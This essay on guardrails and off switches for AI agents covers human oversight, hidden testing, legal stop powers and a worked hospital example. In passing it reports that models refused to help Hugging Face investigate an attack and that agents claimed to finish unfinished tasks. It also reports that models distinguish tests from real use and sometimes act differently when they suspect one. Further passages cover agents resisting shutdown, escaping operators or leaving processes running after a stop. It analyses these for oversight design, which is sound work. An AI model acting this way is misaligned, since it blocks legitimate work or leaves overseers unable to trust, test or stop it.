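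Formal rules can also shift blame onto the human operator. According to Elish, an autopilot meets its certification standard as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so a failed handover counts as the pilot's failure. Giving a company employee a stop button could have the same effect, because any accident can then look like the employee's failure to press it.

Elish thinks self-driving cars will probably create moral crumple zones too. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 after its software failed to recognise her. The car's built-in automatic braking would probably have stopped it in time, but was off while Uber's software was driving. The safety driver had been looking down. Within days, the local police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault, but did not rule out charges against the driver.

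The driver's job was to watch the road, so she may well deserve part of the blame. Elish argues that such a person can end up with nearly all of it. Her evidence is a handful of famous accidents and their coverage in the American press, which cannot show how often this happens. She also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents while its screen indicated that it had delivered no dose. Few people blamed the technicians, because investigators had found the manufacturer at fault before the public heard of the accidents. An operator's best protection may be a reliable record that investigators can read quickly.

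### What the person in the loop is for

Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments, and found two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. They tend to defer to a machine when it is wrong and override it when it is right, and their attention fades when they rarely have to act. Second, and as a result, the promise of human oversight makes faulty algorithms look acceptable and helps agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm. Green argues that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it at all, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and win public approval.

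In the experiments described earlier, paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, which supports Green's first point. But the policies he studied deal with government decisions about people, and a person who considers one case at a time may do better than one who faces a stream of requests from an agent.

Catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price distinguish several roles that person can play and urge policymakers to choose one before they require a human. Perez lists five of these roles, which the table applies to an AI agent that screens job applicants.

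| Role | What the person is there to do | Is a stop button enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch and reverse mistaken rejections | No. The person must see the applications and be able to change a result. |
| Resilience | Keep recruitment going if the agent fails | Only in part. The person also needs the time and skill to take over. |
| Justificatory | Give applicants reasons for a decision | No. The person must know why the agent rejected someone. |
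| Dignitary | Make sure that applicants are not treated as mere data | No. Halting the agent does not give anyone a hearing. |
| Accountability | Answer for the outcome | Only if the person had enough control for this to be fair. |

Crootof and her co-authors warn that a combination of human and machine can have the worst weaknesses of each. They add that designers have an incentive to keep a person in the loop even if that person has no effective way to act. Perez concludes that a law on stopping should not start from the human overseer, because the safest design is sometimes a machine that stops itself and then calls for a person.

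### The case for human oversight

Baum and colleagues defend human oversight but accept much of this criticism. If a person reviews every action, there is little point in having an agent, and if they review only the overall pattern afterwards, the harm may already have happened. Baum and colleagues would therefore put most of the human effort before and after the agent's work. The person in charge first writes down the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the values it should consider and the conditions in which it must hand control back to a human. They later inspect what the agent did and revise the instructions.

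Their example is an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. Over a week, it declines many meetings, each for a good reason, such as a clash with an earlier booking. Most of these meetings are with students, because students tend to ask at short notice. A guardrail that checked each refusal separately would pass them all, and a stop button would not help because nobody would see a reason to press it. Only someone who looked at the whole week would notice that the agent was undermining the leader's duty to supervise her students.

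Baum and colleagues also have an answer to the problem of misplaced blame. They hold that the leader must explain and justify what happened even if she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. Having to explain does not mean she deserves blame. She is judged on whether her instructions and inspections were good enough for someone in her role, not on whether she foresaw a particular refusal.

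Starting with the person who set the terms is fairer than blaming whoever was nearest. But after a death, the public may not separate answering from blame as carefully as philosophers do, and Elish's cases give little reason to expect it. The argument also depends on a real opportunity to take precautions, which an employee does not have when required to supervise an agent whose limits someone else set. Baum and colleagues would then look to the company, which must appoint a competent overseer, and to the supplier, which must provide an agent that people can oversee.

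They accept that if people cannot yet oversee a high-risk agent properly, the company should wait to deploy it. This could rule out many deployments, because in tests they cite, agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished.

### The harm that stopping does

Stopping an agent may affect people who depend on what it was doing, so it is not necessarily a neutral choice. Perez argues that the law has to consider the risk of stopping too much together with the risk of stopping too little. Hall notes that whoever decides may have to act before all the information is available.

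A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose an agent orders medicines for a hospital and a pharmacist suspects a fault. If the agent is faulty, leaving it on will harm 20 patients. Stopping it will delay some treatments and harm 4 patients, whether or not there is a fault. If p is the probability of a fault, stopping does less expected harm when:

20 × p > 4, or p > 20%

If hospital staff are ready to place the orders by hand, so that stopping harms only 1 patient, the threshold falls to 5%. The figures are invented, but they show that a good fallback has moral as well as practical value, because it makes stopping the right choice on much weaker evidence.

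The calculation counts all harm equally, but many people think causing harm is worse than allowing it. If the pharmacist gave double weight to the 4 patients harmed by her own decision, she would need to be more than 40% sure of a fault before she stopped the agent. The objection to this weighting is that the hospital chose to install the agent, so the hospital also causes the harm the agent does while running. That seems right for the hospital as a whole, and it is a reason not to treat leaving the agent on as blameless.

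A proportionate stop is the narrowest one that will end the danger. If the pharmacist could block orders for only one drug, far fewer patients would suffer from a mistaken stop. Anthropic had no such option in June 2026, when it withdrew two models from everyone to comply with an order that named only foreign nationals. A company that does not build narrow stops in advance must either stop more than it needs to or stop nothing.

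Weighing the effects of stopping an AI agent seems to conflict with the rule that nobody should have to consider the effects before pressing a machine's emergency stop, but the machine's designer has already weighed them. A company could do the same for an AI agent, though it would have to repeat the work regularly because the people and systems that depend on the agent can change from week to week.

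Some philosophers argue that a conscious AI system could have interests of its own, and that shutting it down might then wrong it. Nobody has shown that any current system is conscious, and an agent that resists shutdown may do so only because staying on helps it finish a task. One reply is that the operator can stop a system without destroying it, by keeping the model and its records and starting it again later. Concern for a system's interests therefore favors suspending it over deleting it, but hardly justifies leaving a dangerous system running.

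### The harm that restraint does

The harm guardrails do is easier to overlook, because people seldom report a useful action that never happened. This harm was unusually visible in July 2026, when commercial models refused to help Hugging Face investigate the attack on its systems.

Rules block good actions partly because they are poorly designed, but Baum and colleagues think no list of rules could avoid this entirely. The research leader's agent may have a rule to decline unsolicited media requests, which doesn't fit when the request comes from a journalist who is also one of her long-standing collaborators. She can add an exception, but a later case may call for an exception to that exception. They conclude that an agent's instructions should include the reasons for each rule, so that the agent and its owner can recognise cases the rule was not meant for.

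An agent that can set a rule aside for good reasons can also do so for bad ones, such as the "GO" that one agent accepted from another during the attack on Hugging Face. A rigid rule is therefore better where a mistake would be serious and hard to reverse, even though it will sometimes block a good action. For less serious matters, the agent could refer unusual cases to a person, as long as there are few enough for the person to consider each properly.

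Designers can sometimes avoid the choice by changing the surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot safely deal with pedestrians and cyclists. Separate lanes reduce the judgement the car needs, but they take space from other road users, who may not have agreed to give it up.

Another objection is that developers fix values in advance for people who had no part in choosing them. Reasonable people disagree about what an agent should do, and the right answer depends on the setting. A care robot, for example, should respond more readily to signs of distress than a robot in a shop, so giving both the same sensitivity would probably be wrong for at least one of them.

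Fixed values are easier to defend when a public authority has chosen them. A self-driving car should follow the traffic rules of the society it drives in, even if its owner disagrees with them. A private developer has no comparable mandate, although its rules may still be good. Baum and colleagues want those affected to be able to challenge an agent's instructions, which requires a recognised right to complain and the resources to use it. A rejected job applicant with neither could not challenge the rules even if they were published.

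### Bystanders, deployers, developers and governments

Anyone near an escalator may press its stop button, because people in danger should not need permission to protect themselves. The moral case for letting anyone stop an AI agent is weaker, because few bystanders can see what an agent is doing and an impostor can pose as someone entitled to stop it. A narrower right, to stop an agent only in one's own systems or one's own case, avoids most of these problems. Hugging Face needed nobody's permission to remove OpenAI's agents from its own systems, and a job applicant could reasonably ask for a human decision in her own case without being able to halt everyone else's screening.

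The company that deploys an agent usually knows best who depends on it. But the company may not know how the agent works, and it loses money when the agent stops. Van den Hoven argues that pilots should check before a flight whether the aircraft's systems will let them do what they ought to do. If they don't, they may be responsible for an accident they could no longer prevent once in the air. By the same argument, before relying on an agent, a company should test whether it can stop the agent. Designers have a duty to make such checks feasible.

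Developers have the most knowledge and can often act fastest, but they would be judging themselves. Shutting down a model has competitive as well as operational costs, as Michael Vermeer of RAND told Hall. *Building an Off Switch for AI* (Hadfield, 2023) discusses the view that OpenAI's nonprofit board was meant to be an off switch. In November 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. The columnist Ezra Klein took this as evidence that such a board is powerless against billions of dollars. The episode was an imperfect test, because the board had complained about Altman's lack of candour and had not tried to stop a dangerous model. Still, it makes a promise of self-restraint harder to rely on when so much money is at stake.

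A government can protect people who are neither customers nor shareholders. Hadfield proposes that states register advanced models and ban trade in unregistered ones. A state could then end legal trade in a model by removing it from the register. But officials could also use this power to punish a company they dislike or to silence a service that criticises them. Nothing published shows that this was the motive for the June 2026 order to Anthropic, but outsiders cannot rule it out because, as Perez notes, the order is unpublished and its legal basis unstated.

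Anthropic asked for a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", without denying that the government should be able to block unsafe models. The company had an interest in making itself harder to stop, but the request is still reasonable, because a government with good evidence should usually be able to show it to a court, in private if necessary.

Governments denied a formal power could still use informal pressure. Also in June 2026, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. According to Perez, OpenAI complied under protest, and the government's leverage came from voluntary agreements. When a company gives in to a request, there is no order for it to challenge in court and no decision for the public to examine.

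## Proposals that combine guardrails with the power to stop

An emergency stop protects people only once somebody has noticed that a system is going wrong. Arnold and Scheutz, in *The “big red button” is too late* (2018), objected that researchers had concentrated on making the stop button work, and had left open how anyone would detect the fault and how much harm the system might do first. In one of the paper's examples, a rescue robot that tries to report as many wounded people as possible discovers that injuring a healthy person gives it one more casualty to report. An operator with a stop button might not learn of this until the robot had already injured someone.

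Arnold and Scheutz would keep the button as a backup and make continual testing the main safeguard.

### Testing a copy of the system in secret

In their design, the AI system runs inside a virtual machine (a software imitation of a computer) and cannot see the layer beneath it, the "ethical core", which carries out the tests.

1. At a random moment, the core matches a simulated world to what the system's sensors are reporting.
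2. It copies the whole system and connects the copy to the simulation. The original carries on working.
3. It puts the copy in a situation with a clearly right response, such as meeting a healthy person during a rescue.
4. If the copy responds correctly, the core shuts the copy down and the original never learns of the test.
5. If the copy fails, the core stops the original too. A small shutdown program takes over its motors and brings it to an orderly halt before the power goes off.

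Testing a copy keeps the original available and leaves it with no memory of the test. Secrecy matters because a system that recognises a test can behave well only until the test ends. Volkswagen's engineers, for example, programmed cars to reduce their emissions when they detected an emissions test.

One failed test stops the real system, so even rare false failures add up. If the core tests a sound system every hour and 1 test in 1,000 fails by mistake, the chance of a needless shutdown within 30 days is about 51%. Requiring a second failure before the shutdown would greatly reduce that chance, provided the two tests didn't share the same flaw.

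Arnold and Scheutz would prefer systems that have explicit ethical rules and whose behaviour people could verify in advance. They propose hidden testing for systems that nobody can inspect, and accept that passing the tests does not prove a system safe. They have no method yet for harms that build up slowly or that arise through other systems.

### Whether today's models would notice

The design relies partly on an argument from computing that it is easier to set an ethical problem with a known answer than to solve one, however intelligent the system. But a model that already knows what people consider right can simply give the expected answer when it suspects a test.

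Current models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve models which of 746 records came from tests and which from real conversations. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three large developers did better than its predecessors. Because the study asked models to make this judgment, it does not show how often they consider whether they are being tested when no one asks.

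For robots, the evidence is more favourable to hidden testing. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that controlled simulated robots in hazardous tasks. Where their reasoning was visible, the models suspected a test in 19% of cases when they gave a single response, but in only 6% when they controlled the robot step by step. They rarely remarked that the world was simulated, although the images did not look like photographs. Most of the suspicion came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the cases where it suspected a test and in 39% of its other cases. In one case, however, a model that suspected a test reasoned that refusing might be the correct answer, but guessed that it was supposed to pour a liquid and had the robot pour it.

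An assessment can become unreliable when a model often suspects it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge one leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) made tests more realistic in two ways. They had a copy of the model under test criticise each step of the simulation, and they ran the model inside a coding agent's program. Using both methods made the simulations harder to recognise as tests than using either alone.

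In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI built tests from real conversations with an earlier model. They removed identifying details and had a new model write the next reply. The new model suspected a test about as often as models do in real use. Predicted rates of misbehaviour broadly matched the rates after release, although for the newest model they were no better on average than assuming that nothing would change. One kind of cheating was 21 times as common as predicted. The largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulated and real environments, and realistic tools were the hardest part to simulate. A hidden test of the invoice agent, for example, would need a convincing imitation of a bank as well as a copied conversation.

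Computer security has long had the same problem, because some malware behaves harmlessly while analysts watch it. *Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues, 2026) recommends unpredictable retests after deployment and "shadow executions", which let an agent run realistically without irreversible effects. Both resemble what Arnold and Scheutz proposed. The paper also recommends treating an agent's attempts to probe its surroundings as a warning sign.

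An operator learns more from a failed hidden test than from a passed one, because a model that had recognised the test would usually have behaved better. Hidden tests are therefore useful for prompting a review, but a long run of passes is a poor reason to relax an agent's limits.

### Perez's four questions

Evidence of a fault is of little use unless someone has the authority to act on it. Perez argues that stopping a system is a legal and institutional practice as well as a technical one, and that anyone designing a way to stop a system has to answer four questions.

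| Question | A case where the answer was missing or inadequate |
|---|---|
| What can someone interrupt? | Knight Capital had no procedure for shutting down its faulty router. |
| Who may stop it? | No institution had the authority to suspend the COMPAS program. |
| What evidence justifies a stop? | OpenAI's staff found the agents' message board and let the test continue. |
| Whose knowledge counts? | A hospital that sees a model fail has no say in whether it keeps running elsewhere. |

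His reforms have two layers, which he calls risk reduction and adaptation. Risk reduction is meant to ensure that someone can stop a dangerous system. Each company that controls a point where an agent can be halted would have to maintain the means to do so, and all of these companies would agree on an interruption plan before deployment. He worries about relying on voluntary cooperation. When the Conficker worm spread from November 2008, antivirus firms, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it, but a participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

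Perez would let a supervising agency order cloud companies and others that run an agent's infrastructure to interrupt a specified activity when serious harm is imminent. The order would have to give reasons, limit the disruption to other users, and state the conditions for restarting and who may certify that they have been met. It would expire after a short time unless the agency showed again that it was necessary. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no such time limit.

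Risk reduction also includes rules on evidence. A company that uses an AI system would get access to the provider's records of how it tested the system. The company would report a serious incident to the authority and the provider at the same time, whereas EU law now requires it to inform the provider first. If the company's evidence was credible, the authority would have to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision within a set period. Outside evaluators would have a right to inspect models and contest the developer's findings.

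A short deadline for that decision might have helped with the 47 agents in Perez's data that kept running even though someone could have stopped them.

Adaptation assumes that some stops will fail anyway, and Perez takes the idea from climate law. It has four main parts:

- Physical equipment that an agent controls has a marked manual stop that anyone present can use without a password.
- Hospitals, banks and utilities maintain a minimum service while an AI system is off, such as enough to triage patients or authorise payments. Perez finds no such duty in the AI laws he surveyed or in existing American rules on business continuity.
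- Some irreversible actions wait for a set time before they take effect, so that a person can cancel them.
- Institutions keep offline copies of essential records and practise restoring them.

The waiting period is a guardrail, so even a plan built around stopping depends on limits that someone has set beforehand.

### The least disruptive stop

During an incident, officials need a quicker procedure. Feldgoise and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) propose one based on four questions. Where does the incident originate? Which measure, or combination of measures, would end it with the least disruption? Who controls that measure, and how can officials reach them? How will anyone verify that it worked?

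The measures needed depend on the incident. Blocking an internet address or an account may be enough to stop a criminal who uses a commercial model. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures at once, and the parties that control them would have to coordinate.

The attack on Hugging Face suggests that the questions should not always come in that order. If the company had looked for the source before stopping the intrusion, the agents would have had more time. A victim should usually contain an attack before tracing it. Verification can also take days, as it did when OpenAI shut down its model.

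### Oversight that keeps up with the agent

Choosing a measure takes time, and the agent may keep acting meanwhile. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, which analyses a coding agent inside an AI company, requires that people and monitors be able to detect and stop any safety-relevant action faster than the agent can carry it out. If they can't, the company must slow the agent down or hold its outputs until oversight catches up.

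People cannot review most actions within seconds. The study's model, based on public documents, assumes that human review starts about 30 minutes after an agent has finished. Holding the outputs is then often the only practical choice, and the requirement gives the minimum length of Perez's waiting period:

waiting period ≥ time to detect + time to decide + time to carry out the stop

The study also requires that the agent's work never make a safe shutdown impossible. If other systems come to depend on the agent in a way that prevents one, the company must restore its ability to shut the agent down before the agent continues. Among the ways a correct stop order can fail, the study lists these:

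- The stop works only if the agent cooperates.
- Processes that the agent started keep running after it has ended.
- A stored credential still works after someone has withdrawn the permission.
- The stop interrupts a job after the agent has deleted the old data and before it has written the new.

Stopping an agent does not stop other agents it has delegated work to, according to Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*. The article criticises a risk-management guide from the University of California, Berkeley, for relying on checkpoints that come after a certain time or number of actions, when the important decisions may already have taken effect. It proposes requiring approval before each sensitive action, capping the agent's speed and spending, and following any stop by undoing changes and isolating the agent. These measures are sensible, but the article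 recommends its author's own catalogue of controls and gives no results from testing them.

Even good controls can weaken at the same time. The systems-thinking study describes how staff might grant exceptions, delete alerts that have never caught anything and review more code in the same hours. Each change is reasonable on its own, but they all reduce the safety margin. The study also found that published company policies name someone who may expand a model's use, but nobody who may restrict it. Testing the shutdown mechanism once before launch would not reveal either problem.

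Researchers still regard a dependable off switch as unfinished work. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out research priorities after a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It lists two main difficulties with shutdown: AI systems run in many places at once, and another system has to take over critical tasks such as driving after a shutdown. Another research question in the paper is how operators can isolate a compromised part while essential functions continue.

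### Which rules to automate and where to put people

Koch proposes six criteria for deciding which legal or company rules a program should enforce while an agent runs. Three were mentioned earlier: the rule is exact, the program has the facts in time, and later review would come too late. The other three are that applying the rule should take little social or ethical judgement, the rule should guard against mistakes that are hard to undo, and the records should show clearly what happened and who was responsible. Koch describes the criteria as rules of thumb and has not tried them on working systems. They are most useful for spotting vague rules before a company turns them into misleadingly exact ones.

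For the decisions that need a person, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, describe four modes of oversight for critical infrastructure.

| Mode | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Out of the loop | Nothing in routine operation, which has built-in limits and fallbacks | Balancing a power grid within milliseconds |
| On the loop | Watches, and can interrupt or take over | Predicting when equipment needs maintenance |
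| In the loop | Approves each important action before it happens | Restoring service after a failure |
| In command | Sets the goals, limits and conditions for handing over | Managing a crisis |

One system can use several modes at once or switch between them. The choice depends on how fast the system must respond and how serious an error would be, among other things. Sharma and Pursiainen say that both AI and people can perform poorly in a crisis. An unprecedented event may be outside anything the AI was trained on, while stress and too much information impair human judgement. They therefore want operators to train in simulated emergencies.

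### Where the proposals conflict

Safety engineering provides the timings, safe states and fallbacks. Laws can require cooperation from companies that otherwise have no duty to provide it, and can let courts review mistaken orders. Ethical arguments concern whose harm counts and whether the person accountable for the agent has meaningful human control over it. The proposals have much in common but differ on four practical points.

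CSET wants the least disruptive stop, but under the machinery standards nobody should have to weigh the effects before pressing an emergency button. An operator can satisfy both by preparing a few stops of different sizes and giving staff one default to use when they are unsure.

To protect companies from open-ended bans, Perez's emergency orders lapse unless the agency renews them. Under the systems-thinking study's proposal, an agent should stay off after a serious failure of oversight until its owner has audited what it did and changed the design. An order could lapse before the audit ends, so the company would also need its own duty to keep the agent off.

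Arnold and Scheutz's proposal needs tests that the system cannot recognise, but Perez wants outsiders to examine the evidence. Giving auditors confidential access would help meet both aims. It would also address a weakness in the ethical core, which offers little protection if the developer writes the scenarios and wants to sell the product.

**Open and restricted access.** A stop control that anyone can use is quick to activate but easy to misuse. Perez therefore proposes requiring authentication for commands sent over a network, but not for the manual control on a machine.

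### An agent that orders a hospital's medicines

An agent that orders medicines for a hospital shows how guardrails and the power to stop can work together. It reads the stock records, forecasts demand and sends about 200 orders a day to three wholesalers. All figures in this example are invented. The hospital follows the hierarchy of controls and first removes what risk it can, by leaving orders for controlled drugs such as morphine to a pharmacist.

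| Element | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Limits | The agent can order only listed medicines from the three wholesalers, up to 14 days' use. |
| Waiting period | Routine orders wait 30 minutes. Urgent ones go at once if a pharmacist approves them. |
| Trigger | A separate program reads the medicine cabinets' own counts. It alerts the duty pharmacist when any medicine falls below three days' use and no order is on its way. |
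| Authorised persons | Any pharmacist on duty can pause ordering. Only the chief pharmacist can restart it. |
| Safe state | The agent can send nothing, waiting orders stay frozen, and a named pharmacist is responsible for supply. |
| Fallback | Two staff order 60 essential medicines by telephone from a printed list. |
| Records | A program that the agent cannot alter logs every order, refusal and stop. The hospital keeps a daily offline copy of the stock list. |
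| Restart | The supplier has repaired the fault, the hospital has audited the orders and tested the agent, and the chief pharmacist has signed. |

The 30-minute waiting period allows 2 minutes for an alert to arrive, 20 for the pharmacist to investigate and 3 to block the agent, which leaves 5 to spare. The drawback is that if the wholesalers stop taking same-day orders at 17:00, the agent must place its last routine order by 16:30.

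The limits pass Koch's test because the program can check the medicine, the wholesaler and the quantity before each order. A rule to share a scarce medicine fairly between wards would fail the test, so pharmacists still make that decision. Urgent orders involve a person, but only a few times a day.

At 8:00 on Monday, a software update makes the agent count single ampoules as packs of ten. The hospital uses 60 ampoules of an antibiotic a day and has 240, enough for four days. The agent counts the 240 ampoules as 2,400 and stops ordering. None of the limits can catch the error, because they apply only to orders the agent places.

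The stock trigger does catch it. Just after 8:00 on Tuesday, the supply falls below 180 ampoules (three days' use), and the duty pharmacist gets an alert. Deliveries take a day, so she has time to replace the antibiotic before it runs out on Friday morning.

She then works through CSET's questions. The fault comes from the agent's count, and she finds the same error in 35 other medicines. Blocking orders for only the affected medicines would be the narrowest stop, but she cannot be sure she has found them all, so she withdraws the agent's ordering tool and leaves its other functions running. She controls that tool herself, and confirms with the wholesalers that no new orders are arriving. If the block had failed, the wholesalers could have closed the agent's account, as they had agreed to do before the hospital started using the agent.

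The two staff can each place ten orders an hour, so ordering the 60 essential medicines takes them three hours, while placing all 200 orders would take ten hours. The rest can wait because the hospital has a week's stock of most of those medicines.

The supplier corrects the error on Wednesday. The hospital reviews every order placed since Monday morning and looks for orders the agent should have placed but didn't. It runs a copy of the repaired agent on last month's stock records, with some errors added deliberately. For two more days the agent only proposes orders and staff place them. The chief pharmacist then restores the ordering tool.

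The hospital also adds a daily comparison of the agent's stock figures with the cabinets' counts, which would have exposed the fault on Monday. It now tests a copy of the agent at random times and reports any failure to a pharmacist instead of stopping the agent automatically. Both the trigger and the daily comparison will still miss a shortage if nurses take ampoules without recording them, because the cabinets' counts will be too high. A weekly hand count of the 60 essential medicines would be slow, but it would not depend on those records.
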